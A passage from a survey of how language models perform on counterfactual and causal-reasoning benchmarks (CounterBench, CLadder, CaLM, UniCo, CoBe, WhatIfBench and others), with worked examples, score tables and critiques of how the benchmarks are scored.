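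A model can answer the question about V4 correctly using only one of the two suppositions, because removing V4 alone stops V5 and removing X alone stops everything.

A small change would make it a real cross-world question. Suppose V5 needs only one of V2 and V4, and the question is whether Y would occur without X if V4 were as it would have been with X. V4 happens with X. If we keep V4 but remove X, V5 happens, and so does Y. The answer is yes, but it would be no if we removed X and let V4 follow from the other events. None of CounterBench's five types includes a question of this kind.

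### No visible cost of nesting

With a plain prompt, most of the models scored about 50%, and GPT-4o mini gave the same answer to every question in four of the five types. Comparing types makes more sense with CausalCoT, a prompt that tells the model to extract the causal graph, identify the type of question, write it formally and then work out the answer. The three best models with that prompt had these percentages right:

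| Model | Basic | Joint | Nested | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.4 | 80.8 | 81.6 | 60.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 80.8 | 76.4 | 77.6 | 63.5 |
| Gemini-1.5-flash | 72.4 | 72.4 | 78.4 | 58.5 |

Two of the three models did better on nested questions than on basic ones. With 250 questions of each type, the 95% margin on a difference is about seven points, so these gaps are weak evidence of a real difference. The data show no clear penalty for nesting, though a penalty of a few points is still possible. The sample is large enough to detect larger differences, such as the drop of at least 13 points from basic to backdoor questions in all three models.

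Comparing nested with joint questions is fairer, because both change two events and only the phrasing differs. All three models did slightly better on the nested phrasing. With CoIn, a prompting method that Chen, Singh and colleagues introduce, GPT-4o answered every basic question correctly, but only 88.4% of the nested questions and 90.0% of the joint ones. Eight of the ten models did better on nested than on joint questions with that method. The lower scores on nested questions therefore seem to come from the second change itself rather than from introducing it as a second step.

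Chen, Singh and colleagues also sampled 50 cases to see where answers written with CausalCoT went wrong. They attributed 86% of the errors to inference, where the model identified the causal relationships correctly but derived the wrong outcome from them. Most of the other errors came from misreading the relationships.

One of their printed examples, a joint question, shows how this happens. It includes the rule "not Druk causes Plog", which means that the absence of Druk causes Plog. The model drew an arrow from Druk to Plog, noted that Druk was absent, and wrongly concluded that Plog was absent too. The mistake carried through the rest of the chain, and the model answered no instead of yes. Accuracy also fell as the number of events grew, which fits this kind of error, since a longer chain has more places to make one.

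### Newer models, conflicting scores

All ten models date from before 2025. Two teams have since run newer ones on CounterBench, and their results are hard to reconcile. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, asked for one-word answers, and every OpenAI model they tried scored between 48% and 53%, including GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning switched on (52.1%). Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Universal Causal Reasoner*, report 69.9% for Qwen3-32B and 68.3% for Olmo 3.1 32B, both much smaller open models. Clarke and colleagues tested the same Olmo model and got 50.4%.

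The same model's scores differ by 18 points, so the gap probably comes from the prompt or the scoring. A model that gives the same answer to every question will score 50% on a test where half the answers are yes, and it might have a reason to answer that way. Dai and colleagues point out that CounterBench never defines its shorthand. If "Blaf causes Ziklo" allows other causes of Ziklo, then removing Blaf doesn't determine whether Ziklo occurs, and many of the questions have no definite answer.

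Clarke and colleagues seem to go too far in reading the chance-level scores as a sign that success on other causal benchmarks doesn't carry over. GPT-4o, a much older model, got three quarters of these questions right with a more helpful prompt, so GPT-5.6 Sol can probably follow a chain of seven events. Clarke and colleagues also tried a random forest, a simple statistical classifier, which used only surface features such as question length and the presence of certain words. It scored 79.1%, so the wording of CounterBench's questions reveals a good deal about the answers. Both teams give a single overall score for the benchmark, so the older results are better evidence on nesting.

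### Effects through a mediator

Natural direct and indirect effects, which divide an effect between its routes, combine two worlds. Two benchmarks include questions about them. CLadder, which Zhijing Jin and colleagues released in 2023, is a program that generates yes/no questions of ten types. As *RE-IMAGINE* (2025) describes it, each question starts from a causal graph of two-valued variables, an engine computes the answer, and a template puts the problem into ordinary language. In *Causal Evaluation of Language Models*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2024) built a larger benchmark, CaLM, which also requires numerical answers to four decimal places for these effects.

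In one CaLM question about three invented variables, kdns affects jazt, which affects ftog. Jazt is low with probability 0.9313 when kdns is low, and with probability 0.7767 when kdns is high. With kdns low, ftog is high with probability 0.5564 if jazt is low and 0.9241 if jazt is high. If kdns stayed low but jazt changed to whatever it would have been with kdns high, how much would the probability of high ftog increase?

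We do the inner counterfactual first. With kdns high, jazt would be low with probability 0.7767 and high with probability 0.2233. We then take those probabilities back to the world where kdns is low, and the chance that ftog is high is

0.7767 × 0.5564 + 0.2233 × 0.9241 = 0.6385.

With kdns low and jazt left alone, the same sum gives

0.9313 × 0.5564 + 0.0687 × 0.9241 = 0.5817.

The difference is 0.0568, which is the indirect effect. Write X for kdns, M for jazt and Y for the event that ftog is high, with 0 for low and 1 for high. The formula is

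indirect effect = Σₘ P(Y | X = 0, M = m) × [P(M = m | X = 1) − P(M = m | X = 0)].

It holds as long as no other variable influences both the mediator and the outcome, or kdns and either of them.

The question is worded as a cross-world counterfactual, but the nesting doesn't change the answer because kdns has no direct effect on ftog in the graph. Once jazt has its new value, holding kdns low makes no difference. A solver who overlooked the instruction to hold kdns low and computed the total effect of raising it would also get 0.0568. The question would reveal this mistake only if kdns also affected ftog directly.

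Some questions can be answered without the inner step. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training* (2025) gives an example in CLadder's style. Rixq affects zuph, and zuph affects xevu. The probability of xevu is 48% without rixq and 36% with it. The question is whether rixq negatively affects xevu through zuph. All of rixq's effect on xevu runs through zuph, so the indirect effect is 36 − 48 = −12 percentage points, and the answer is yes.

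A question nearly identical to the rixq question, with 3% in both groups, can be answered from those two percentages because it excludes unmentioned causes. The right answer is "no". Dai and colleagues mistakenly list the question as unanswerable because it gives no probabilities for the middle variable.

CaLM's sample question about a direct effect has a more serious flaw. It asks for the natural direct effect of mktt on oroo, supposing that "the mediator keeps constant", but its graph has no mediator between the two. The expected answer, 0.1877, is just 0.8817 − 0.6940. Dai and colleagues found the same problem in another CaLM question.

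### Scores on CLadder

Clarke and colleagues generated a new set of CLadder questions, with 1,200 each for direct and indirect effects. The table shows the percentage of correct answers and includes three question types without this nesting: the average effect of an intervention, its effect on those who received the treatment, and a plain counterfactual in a deterministic model.

| Solver | Direct | Indirect | Average effect | Effect on the treated | Plain counterfactual |
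|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.2 | 70.8 | 95.6 | 71.1 | 61.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no reasoning | 82.2 | 87.2 | 97.4 | 84.1 | 72.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with reasoning | 91.1 | 93.5 | 99.1 | 88.3 | 93.4 |
| Random forest | 81.2 | 81.5 | 96.8 | 99.0 | 48.6 |

GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning correctly answers more than 90% of the nested questions, which ask about direct and indirect effects. It does worse on these than on questions about average effects, but better than on questions about effects on the treated, which involve a single counterfactual. These results give no evidence that nested questions are especially hard for it.

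But the random forest, which does no causal reasoning, gets about 81% on both types after training on CLadder questions. Clarke and colleagues conclude that language models probably saw CLadder data in training and learned similar shortcuts. When they removed the background and the causal graph from the questions, the overall accuracy of five leading models fell by at most 4.2 points. When they removed probabilities needed for the calculation, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance.

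Their evidence shows that a high CLadder score doesn't prove causal reasoning, but it is weaker as an account of what the models do. If GPT-5.6 Sol relied on the forest's shortcuts, it should do well where the forest does, but it scores 93.4% on plain counterfactuals, where the forest is at chance, and ten points below the forest on effects on the treated. A model could also guess above chance without the numbers even if it had never seen CLadder, because in part of the benchmark the direction of an effect follows from the story, and a model with ordinary knowledge of the world could often guess it.

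The answer key has mistakes too. Dai and colleagues checked 50 CLadder questions by hand and judged eight to be faulty, mostly because of ambiguous wording. One of their examples asks whether an event is more likely than not. The probabilities make it 41.2% likely, but the key's answer is "yes". Even if they judged some questions too harshly, a difference of a few points between two models that both score above 90% may be weak evidence that one reasons better.

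### Nesting, formula or arithmetic?

A yes/no question about an effect needs only its sign, so a model can get the size badly wrong and still score. Dai and colleagues' own benchmark, UniCo, asks for the probability or effect itself in most of its 18 question types. The models did much worse on it:

| Model | Observed difference | Single counterfactual | Direct effect | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
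| Qwen3-8B | 23.4 | 20.6 | 13.2 | 7.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 28.0 | 25.9 | 25.9 | 18.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 39.0 | 36.0 | 52.0 | 35.0 |

The observed difference is how much more often an outcome occurs among cases with some feature than among cases without it. Questions about it are a useful control because they require a lot of calculation with probabilities but no supposition. GPT-5.4-mini got only 39% of them right. It did no worse on direct and indirect effects, allowing for the small sample of 100 questions per type. For this model, working with the probabilities seems to be a larger obstacle than nesting.

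Qwen3-8B, by contrast, did much worse on direct and indirect effects than on single counterfactuals. There are over a thousand questions of each type, so chance doesn't explain the gap. This is the closest these benchmarks come to showing a penalty for nesting. But a model that didn't know the formulas would show the same pattern, and some evidence suggests this was the problem. After training on UniCo's worked answers, the same model scored 50.7% on direct effects and 42.7% on indirect ones, both higher than its 34.7% on single counterfactuals. If combining two worlds were the main difficulty, the model should still have done worse on the nested types.

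A solver who knows the right formula can answer most of these questions without reasoning about the two worlds jointly. In 95.5% of the direct- and indirect-effect questions that UniCo's generator produced without filtering, no other variable influenced both the mediator and the outcome. In those cases, a formula like the one for kdns works with ordinary conditional probabilities. Filtering lowered the share only to about nine in ten. Qwen3-8B did worse on the remaining questions of both types, scoring 7.1% against 13.9% in one and 1.8% against 7.8% in the other. Those questions come closest to testing cross-world reasoning, but they also tend to have more variables and more arithmetic.

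The form of a question also affects accuracy. Dai and colleagues posed the same kinds of problem in symbols, Python code and short stories. Qwen3-8B scored 16.1% on the code, 19.8% on the stories and about 28% on the symbols, excluding questions about the graph alone. Those questions are easier and exist only in symbolic form, and including them gives the reported symbolic score of 35.4%.

Clarke and colleagues cite a 2025 study of compositional causal reasoning by Jacqueline Maasch and colleagues. OpenAI's o1 was the only model whose performance didn't decline as the questions became more complex. This complexity covers more than nesting, but the result suggests that any penalty depends heavily on the model.

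Nesting can't explain GPT-5.4-mini's 17-point gap between direct and indirect effects. Each effect is the difference between one cross-world term and one ordinary term, so the two are equally nested. One possible cause is that "indirect effect" has two definitions. UniCo uses the one with the treatment withheld, and a model that used the other would often get a different number and be marked wrong. The two definitions would usually agree on CLadder, where only the sign counts, and GPT-5.6 Sol does slightly better there on indirect effects than on direct ones. Checking whether GPT-5.4-mini's wrong answers are correct under the other definition would test this explanation.

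## Inferring hidden facts and following the consequences of a change

CounterBench and CLadder mostly give the solver the facts that the answer depends on, but incident logs often leave such facts out. To work out how long an outage would have lasted without an alert, a reviewer first has to infer how bad the fault was, then trace the effects of removing the alert while leaving everything else as it was. Nested questions about real events depend on both steps. Several recent benchmarks test one or both, but none sets out to test one counterfactual inside another.

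### One program, asked about twice

In *Executable Counterfactuals*, Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested the first step, abduction, with short computer programs. Each program takes an input x and uses a hidden number r. The model sees the code, one input and the resulting output, and must say what the output would have been for a different input with r unchanged. A second version of each question is identical except that it reveals r, so the difference between the two scores should show how much having to infer r hurts the model's performance.

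In one of the programs, r is a whole number from 2 to 8. If the input x is above 15, the program returns x + r when r is below 5, and r × x otherwise. If x is 15 or less, it returns r − x. Suppose an input of 20 gave 23. Then r must be 3, because multiplying 20 by 5 or more gives at least 100. With an input of 10, the program would have returned 3 − 10 = −7. If the question had revealed that r was 3, the solver could have ignored the first run and just run the program on 10.

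Often more than one value of r fits. Vashishtha and colleagues create this kind of ambiguity by having a program return only the remainder after dividing its result by a number. Suppose the same program did this with 7, and an input of 20 gave 2. Then r could be 3, since 23 leaves a remainder of 2, or 5, since 100 does too. With an input of 16, r = 3 would give 19, which leaves 5, and r = 5 would give 80, which leaves 3, so the full answer is "5 or 3". Exact-match scoring gives credit only for the complete list with nothing extra. F1 gives partial credit, so "5" alone would earn 67%.

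Accuracy fell by 25–40% for models such as OpenAI's o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 when r was hidden. These are the exact-match percentages with r hidden, by type of program:

| Model | Short, branching | Long, branching | Loops | Three hidden numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 25.6 | 32.9 | 4.4 | 41.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.6 | 59.0 | 46.9 | 58.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 69.1 | 77.9 | 63.1 | 47.9 |
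| o4-mini | 76.2 | 90.2 | 74.4 | 42.3 |

Vashishtha and colleagues write that reasoning models such as o4-mini are nearly perfect when they know r but get less than half right when they don't. For o4-mini, this holds only on programs with three hidden numbers. o4-mini did better on long branching programs than on short ones, so length alone doesn't make the programs hard.

On short branching programs, o4-mini had an F1 of 91.1%, so its inexact answers still averaged about 63%. A solver that listed one of two valid outputs would score close to that, so o4-mini may often have stopped at the first value of r that fitted. With three hidden numbers, its inexact answers averaged about 17%, so most of them were wrong rather than incomplete.

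There is only one answer once r is known, so part of the 25–40% drop comes from having to find every value that fits rather than just one. Missing some of those values is still a real weakness in a reviewer, since an investigator who stops at the first explanation of an accident can easily be wrong about what would have prevented it.

The benchmark *CausalT5k* (2026) suggests that models also misjudge how much can be concluded from the evidence. GPT-5.2 answered 59.5% of its counterfactual questions correctly, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 56.0%. In 15% of cases, GPT-5.2 said the answer depended on something further when the question had a definite answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small older model, made the opposite mistake 34% of the time, inventing causes that weren't in the scenario. Oddly, the much older GPT-4 Turbo scored 71.5%, and hedging less explains only three points of its 12-point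 lead over GPT-5.2.

### Word problems and shortcuts

Vashishtha and colleagues also wrote school-style word problems with a hidden quantity. In one, Ravi orders catering trays at $68 each, with a 14% discount before an unstated service fee is added to each tray. Six trays cost $353.88, and the task is to find what 11 would have cost. The six discounted trays come to $350.88, which leaves $3 in fees, or 50 cents a tray. Eleven trays would have cost $643.28 plus $5.50 in fees, or $648.78.

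GPT-4o got 93.1% of these word problems right when they stated the hidden quantity and 68.6% when they didn't. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy fell from 95.1% to 82.2%. Each problem has a single answer, so the need to list several can't explain the mistakes. The word problems are therefore probably cleaner evidence that inferring a hidden fact is hard for these models.

But Ravi's problem can be solved without inferring the fee. Every part of the bill grows in proportion to the number of trays, so dividing $353.88 by 6 and multiplying by 11 also gives $648.78. Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (2025) prove in *Counterfactual reasoning* that similar shortcuts exist for a broad class of equations. If y = βx + u, where u is the hidden background, then changing x to x′ gives y′ = y + β(x′ − x), which the solver can calculate by knowing β, without writing down u.

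Miller and colleagues trained small networks, of the kind used in language models, on only this task. Each network saw a series of (x, y) pairs that shared one β, then a pointer to one of the pairs and a new value of x. With enough examples, the predictions were close to the best possible. One version lacked attention, the mechanism that lets a network copy information from earlier in its input, and it failed. Networks of this design can therefore carry a hidden background over to an imagined case. This doesn't show that a general-purpose model does so when it reads an incident report, because such a model wasn't trained for that alone.

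### Trying values one by one

Vashishtha and colleagues read the models' written reasoning and found three typical failures. Some models tried every possible value of r. Others assumed a value, on the grounds that the problem would otherwise be too complex. A third group split the problem into more and more cases and repeated themselves.

Assuming a value for a hidden variable skips abduction, but trying values in turn can be a sensible way to infer it. One of the printed loop programs keeps two running totals. At each step it adds r to the first total, and it subtracts five whenever the first total exceeds the second. An input of 10 gave 36, and the model must work out what an input of 8 would have given. Solving for r with algebra is awkward because the subtractions depend on r, so many programmers would try values instead. With the input at 10, setting r to 8, 9 and 10 gives outputs of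 35, 36 and 37. So r is 9, and an input of 8 would have given 23.

This matters because Vashishtha and colleagues had o4-mini grade each trace for planning, and told it to give the lowest mark to any trace that starts by trying values without using the observed output to narrow them down. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored higher on planning than a 32-billion-parameter one on three of the four types of program. They conclude that larger models compute more accurately but are no better at abduction. Yet the larger model got more answers exactly right on all four types. It may be just as good at finding r but less inclined to start by using the output to narrow down the values.

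### When nothing is hidden

Vashishtha and colleagues also criticize earlier tests, including CounterBench, on broader grounds. They argue that a question that states everything relevant requires only interventional reasoning, even if its wording is counterfactual. Another of their examples is a well-known test that asks models to add 27 and 62 in base 9, where the answer is 100 and not 89. The model has no earlier event to explain and no hidden facts to infer.

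The complaint is fair about abduction, and high scores on fully stated questions don't show that a model can review real incidents. Vashishtha and colleagues acknowledge that many of these tests were never about causal counterfactuals. But abduction and nesting are separate difficulties. Even if a question about the outage states how bad the fault was, the solver still has to take the number of checks from a night with an alert and use it on a night without one. The programs with hidden numbers require abduction but involve only one supposition, so they don't test nesting.

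### A broken leg and a cloudy sky

The second step is to follow a change through to its effects and stop there. *CoBe*, a 2026 benchmark by Raghavan, Hwang and colleagues, tests this by asking models to rewrite short stories. It has 2,377 scenarios, averaging about 38 words, and words each rewrite request in three slightly different ways.

In one story, Professor Vance has noticed that the night sky stays clear whenever he listens to classical music on his drive to the observatory. On the night of a rare comet, he drives in silence and clouds hide the comet. Music doesn't affect the weather, so clouds would still have hidden it if he had listened to classical music, but in Gemini 3.1 Pro's version of this counterfactual, the sky stays clear and he has a brilliant view.

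In another story, a surgeon sees a fractured femur on a scan and schedules an operation. The model has to rewrite the story as if he had recommended physiotherapy instead. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the scan to show an intact bone and only inflamed soft tissue. In the expected answer, the femur is still fractured, and the baffled staff report the matter to the hospital's medical board. Raghavan and colleagues imagine somebody using the story to teach staff when to report a colleague. Claude's version would be useless for this because it removes the mistake that the staff are supposed to notice.

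Claude reasoned backwards from the new decision to circumstances that would explain it. That would work well for a "didn't" question, such as "if he recommended physiotherapy, what did the scan show?", but a "hadn't" question requires keeping the scan as it was. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) makes the same point about systems that simulate the results of actions. Two simulated runs can both look plausible, but if their hidden backgrounds differ, comparing them doesn't show what the action did. Without reliable abduction, the second run is "only conditional generation with causal language attached".

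CoBe counts five kinds of error:

- changing an event that the supposition couldn't affect
- leaving an event alone that it would affect
- keeping a connecting word that no longer fits, such as "due to" where the new story needs "despite"
- moving a quantity in the wrong direction
- altering an unstated background fact

A rewrite counts as wrong if it contains a single error. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 55.7%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 53.7% and Claude Opus 4.7 52.4%, each with a margin of error of about two points. The models generally made the first kind of error most often. They also did worse on stories where two things are merely correlated, as in the comet story, or where one cause has several effects.

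### How strict is CoBe?

The best models' score of 55% understates how often they follow a change correctly, because a story counts as right only if the model passes every check. If a story involves three checks and a model passes each one 81% of the time, independently of the others, it will get about 53% of the stories right.

The judge that marks the rewrites, Claude Opus 4.7, is also stricter than human experts. Raghavan and colleagues compared its verdicts on 100 rewrites with the majority view of three expert raters, and they agreed on 77. In 21 of the other 23 cases, the judge rejected a rewrite that the experts accepted. The reported figures imply that the experts accepted 67 of the 100 rewrites and the judge only 48, including 46 of the experts' 67. At that rate of 46 in 67, a model whose rewrites the experts always accepted would score only about 69%.

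Raghavan and colleagues say that the judge is better than the raters at subjects such as chemistry and at spotting bad grammar and ambiguity. That may well explain some of the disagreements. But the experts were unanimous on only 65 of the 100 rewrites, which suggests that many items don't have a clear right answer.

Some of the published examples support this suspicion. In one story, the narrator has a family ceremony at a temple in the morning, hears that nearby parking fills up early, and leaves home before sunrise. The model has to edit the story so that parking is abundant. GPT-5.4 Pro had the narrator leave after sunrise, and the judge marked this wrong because a morning ceremony supposedly requires leaving before sunrise anyway. Most readers would probably think the narrator left early because of the parking.

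In another, a gymnast holds a strenuous position on the rings for four seconds, and the model is asked what would happen if she held it for three minutes. Gemini 3.1 Pro described an astonished crowd and a successful dismount. The judge rejected this because no human could hold the position for that long and then land well. But the question's premise was already impossible, so it's hard to say what would follow from it.

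Claude Opus 4.7 is both the judge and one of the models tested. It showed no obvious sign of favouring itself, since it gave itself the lowest score of the three leading models. A neutral second judge would still have helped, particularly because Gemma-27B, a far smaller model, scored only four points below Claude. Raghavan and colleagues take this small gap to mean that greater size does little to improve counterfactual reasoning, but strict marking and doubtful items would also narrow the gaps between scores.

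The three wordings made almost no difference to accuracy, and Raghavan and colleagues infer that the models understood the question but couldn't reason about it. The wordings are too alike to support that, because all three ask for a rewrite, which a model could take as a request for a new story that makes sense. A better check would be to add "leave everything that happened earlier as it was" and see whether the scan still changed. CoBe leaves out instructions like this because it is meant to test how models respond to an ordinary request. Its results are therefore good evidence of what models do by default, but weaker evidence of what they can do.

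Models sometimes change too little. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) had six models alter medical cases just enough to change the correct clinical answer. Only 228 of 900 attempts were valid. In 57% of the failures, the alteration was too slight to change the answer, and in 26% it was too sweeping. MedGemma, Google's medical model, succeeded 62–68% of the time, depending on the difficulty of the questions, so the other five averaged about 17%. This task requires the model to choose the change itself, which seems to be a separate skill from following a change that someone else has specified.

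### With the causes already supplied

A model might fail on a CoBe story because it misunderstands what causes what, or because it understands the causes but doesn't follow the change through them. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning*, separated these possibilities by dividing the task into four stages: picking out the variables, drawing the causal graph, identifying what the question changes, and working out the result. At each stage they gave the model the correct output of the earlier ones. They used 11 existing datasets of text, images, mathematics and code.

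Given the right variables, the seven models drew the graph accurately, with F1 scores mostly above 90%, and they were generally good at identifying the change. They had more trouble with the last stage, which was to predict both the mediator (an intermediate variable, such as how many hours a student would study if she had a tutor) and the final outcome (such as her exam score). GPT-5 scored 92.1% on mediators and 88.0% on outcomes for a set of everyday what-if questions, and 77.8% and 70.1% for a task about matching text to images. Every model scored lower on outcomes than on mediators on every dataset.

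For events that really happened, models usually did better on the outcome than on the mediator, presumably because the text tends to state the outcome and leave the mediator implicit. In the imagined case, the model has to work out both, and it does worse on the outcome, which is further down the chain. This is good evidence that following the consequences is hard even when the model has the right graph. It isn't evidence about abduction, though. Yang and colleagues compute the new outcome from the stated variables alone, with no hidden factor for the individual student, and one of their 11 datasets is the base-9 arithmetic that Vashishtha and colleagues object to.

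### Open questions with no single answer

*The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tests much longer chains of consequences. Its benchmark, WhatIfBench, has 220 open questions from sources such as the xkcd *What If* site and an alternate-history forum. Just over half are about science and technology, and most of the rest about history and society.

There is no single right answer to such questions, so Wang and colleagues give each reply two scores, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. For the process score, GPT-5.4 breaks the reply into claims, draws the causal links between them, and checks whether the reply really states each link. The score is the percentage of links that pass. For the rubric score, it marks the reply from 1 to 10 on several criteria written for that question. The final score is the average of the two:

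| Model | Process | Rubric | Final | Premise drift | Causal gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 65.94 | 63.31 | 64.62 | 14.5 | 49.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 63.39 | 54.82 | 59.11 | 30.3 | 60.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.43 | 52.24 | 56.33 | 38.8 | 61.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 55.78 | 54.50 | 55.12 | 35.5 | 70.3 |
| Qwen3-Max | 58.07 | 46.45 | 52.26 | 38.8 | 59.9 |
| GLM-5.1 | 54.07 | 49.92 | 51.99 | 38.6 | 66.5 |

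The last two columns cover only weak replies, those with a final score below 60, and give the percentage that had each fault. Premise drift means the reply departs from the supposition, for example by reverting to real-world facts. A causal gap is an unsupported or missing step. Since each model had its own weak replies, the figures for different models come from different sets of questions.

*Better Think Thrice* (2026) offers one explanation for why models fall back on real-world facts when reasoning about counterfactuals. In its idealised account, a model trains only on factual questions and answers, so it learns what follows from true premises and has to guess what follows from false ones. But real training data also includes fiction, thought experiments and accident reports, so this can be only part of the explanation.

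Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the process score checks whether a reply states its causal links clearly, not whether the links are true. Confident, clearly worded nonsense could score well, while a sound argument that leaves an obvious step unstated would lose marks. Parser errors also account for some of the lost marks, since human checkers found that about one in ten of the extracted links was invalid.

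A question about American women flying in combat in the Second World War illustrates a different problem with the rubric score. The printed reply, a reasonable short essay, argues that women pilots would have eased shortages without deciding the war, and would have changed the later debate about women in the military. It scored 5 out of 10. Its lowest mark was a 3, because it didn't explain what earlier change in American society would have made the policy possible. It also lost marks for not mentioning Soviet women pilots.

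So this rubric rewards a model for changing the past to make the supposition plausible, while CoBe penalises Claude for doing the same with the scan. Both rules are reasonable, since a historian may want to know how the change could have come about and a reviewer wants only the change itself. But the two benchmarks measure different skills, and a model that followed CoBe's rule perfectly would lose marks on this question.

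The judge, GPT-5.4, is from the same family as the top-scoring model, GPT-5.5, but this doesn't seem to have inflated GPT-5.5's score. When Wang and colleagues marked everything again with Claude Sonnet 5, the ranking stayed the same, scores differed by 0.63 points on average, and GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher than it had with GPT-5.4 as judge. The final scores also correlated well with those of human markers (0.83, compared with 0.94 between the humans).

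Wang and colleagues tested the same six models on CounterBench, and the models scored between 76.7% and 85.7%. The newer OpenAI models that Clarke and colleagues tested had scored about 50% on it when they had to reply in one word, so the new results are further evidence that the prompt or the scoring caused those low scores.

Scores on tests like these can change quickly. GPT-4o solved 4.4% of the loop programs, and o4-mini, released about a year later, solved 74.4%.

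### How the errors could compound

Such errors would presumably compound in a nested question, although these benchmarks did not measure that. The outage example shows how this could happen. On the night with a worse fault than usual, no alert and one check, the outage lasted ten minutes. Without an alert, but with the three checks an alert would have prompted, it would have lasted six minutes.

A solver who assumes an ordinary fault answers four minutes. One who restores the alert as well as the checks answers five, and one who makes both mistakes answers three. A solver who reverts to what the engineer actually did uses one check and answers ten. If a model had an 80% chance of getting each step right (inferring the fault, finding the number of checks and calculating the final outage), and the errors were independent, it would get all three right only 51% of the time.

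Cross-world questions may also be especially likely to cause the mistake that Claude made with the scan. An engineer who checks three times with nothing to alert her seems to need a reason, as does a surgeon who prescribes physiotherapy for a broken femur. A model might supply one by making the fault more noticeable or more severe, and its answer would then be about a different night from the one in the question.

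Yang and colleagues provide indirect evidence that errors compound. They tried one method for improving the early stages of the task and another for improving the later ones. In 11 of 16 comparisons, using both methods improved results by more than the sum of their separate gains, as one would expect if early mistakes spoil later steps. The evidence is weak, though, because the extra gain was never more than 1.4 points.

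Errors may also compound less than the 51% implies. They are unlikely to be independent, because a model that handles one step of a problem well will often handle the next well too. A model that reasons at length may detect an inconsistency and revisit earlier steps.

Some mistakes also cancel out. A solver who wrongly assumes an ordinary fault would put the outage at four minutes without the alert and three with it, keeping three checks in both cases. The correct figures are six and five, but the difference is still one minute, so the solver would get the alert's direct effect right. The errors cancel only because the worse fault adds the same amount to every outage. If it also made each check less useful, the mistake would affect any comparison between nights with different numbers of checks.

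## Planning ahead and regret over actions not taken

An engineer about to deploy a software update asks nested questions about the future, such as "if I deploy and the check fails, would rolling back restore service?" If the deployment goes badly, she may also ask how much better another choice would have been. Game theorists call a precise measure of this difference counterfactual regret, and the strongest poker programs learned their strategies by computing it repeatedly.

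### A plan as a tree of conditionals

A plan with contingencies specifies what to do in each situation that might arise. *Stable-Predictive Optimistic Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Farina, Brown and colleagues, 2019) describes such plans as trees with decision nodes, where the agent chooses an action, and observation nodes, where she learns something that determines which branch she is on. Its example is Kuhn poker, in which each player gets one card from a three-card deck. Even this small game requires the first player to plan six decisions. For each card, she must decide whether to check or raise, and whether to fold or call if she checks and her opponent raises.

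Each path through the tree is a series of nested suppositions, such as "suppose I deploy, in that case suppose the check fails, and in that case suppose I roll back." They concern different variables, so they usually merge into one long if-clause. Deploying and rolling back are interventions, but the failed check is an observation, and it is evidence that the update is faulty. If a colleague had unplugged the check so that it would fail regardless of the update, the failure would not be evidence of a fault. A planner therefore has to infer hidden facts, such as whether the update is faulty, from what happens in an imagined future.

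Suppose waiting until morning causes 12 minutes of downtime on average. If the engineer deploys now, the check passes 80% of the time, and the update then causes five minutes of downtime. If the check fails, she can roll back, which takes 30 minutes, or try to patch the update. Patching takes 10 minutes if it works and 90 if it doesn't, and the two outcomes are equally likely.

Backward induction starts with the last decision and works back to the first. *Watermarking Game-Playing Agents in Perfect-Information Extensive-Form Games* (2026) describes it as passing payoffs from the leaves of the tree to its root. Suppose an engineer must choose between deploying and waiting. After a failed check, patching would take 50 minutes on average, so the engineer would roll back, which takes 30. Deploying therefore takes 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 30 = 10 minutes on average, which is better than waiting.

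If she would patch instead, the expected loss from deploying would be 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 50 = 14 minutes, and she should wait. Her decision should depend on what she would actually do after a failed check, not just on the best thing she could do. If a colleague who always patches is on call tonight, the update should wait until morning. So a wrong answer to the inner question can lead to a wrong decision now, even though the check will probably pass.

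The nesting gets deeper when another player makes some of the choices. In the centipede game, two players take turns, and each can either take the larger share of a common pot, which ends the game, or pass. A player who passes gets less if the other then takes, but more if the other passes too. At the last turn, a selfish player would take. Her opponent can foresee this and would take one turn earlier. The same reasoning applies to every earlier turn, so the first player takes immediately. Nearly all of this reasoning is about turns that the players will never reach if it is right.

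*Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) uses a six-turn version and measures the probabilities a model assigns to taking and passing at each turn. This is a good way to see how a model plays, but it isn't a clean test of backward induction. A model that passes may have failed to reason backwards, or it may expect the other player to pass too, in which case passing is the better choice.

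### Looking ahead without using it

There seems to be no dedicated benchmark of backward induction for language models. The nearest test is *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), which had 27 models play four-in-a-row against each other on a four-by-nine board. GPT-5 then turned 9,696 reasoning traces from the 14 models whose full reasoning was readable into trees. Each tree contained the moves the model had considered, the replies it expected, its answers to those replies, and so on.

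The models looked only 1 to 3.5 moves ahead on average in their deepest lines, depending on the model and counting both players' moves. Earlier research estimated that human players look four to six moves ahead, but it inferred this from their choices rather than from anything they wrote, so the comparison is rough. Models that considered more candidate moves won more often. After Chen and colleagues controlled for the number of candidate moves, looking further ahead made no measurable difference to how often models won.

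They then compared rules for predicting which move a model would choose. One rule scored the positions at the ends of the written tree and applied backward induction, with each player picking her best move. Another scored only the position right after each candidate move. This short-sighted rule predicted better for every model. On turns where only one of these rules was right, it was the short-sighted rule 1,236 times and the backward induction rule 512 times.

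This comparison may be somewhat unfair to backward induction, because a written tree is usually incomplete. If a model considers only one reply to a move and overlooks a stronger one, backward induction on that tree will overrate the move, a problem the short-sighted rule doesn't have.

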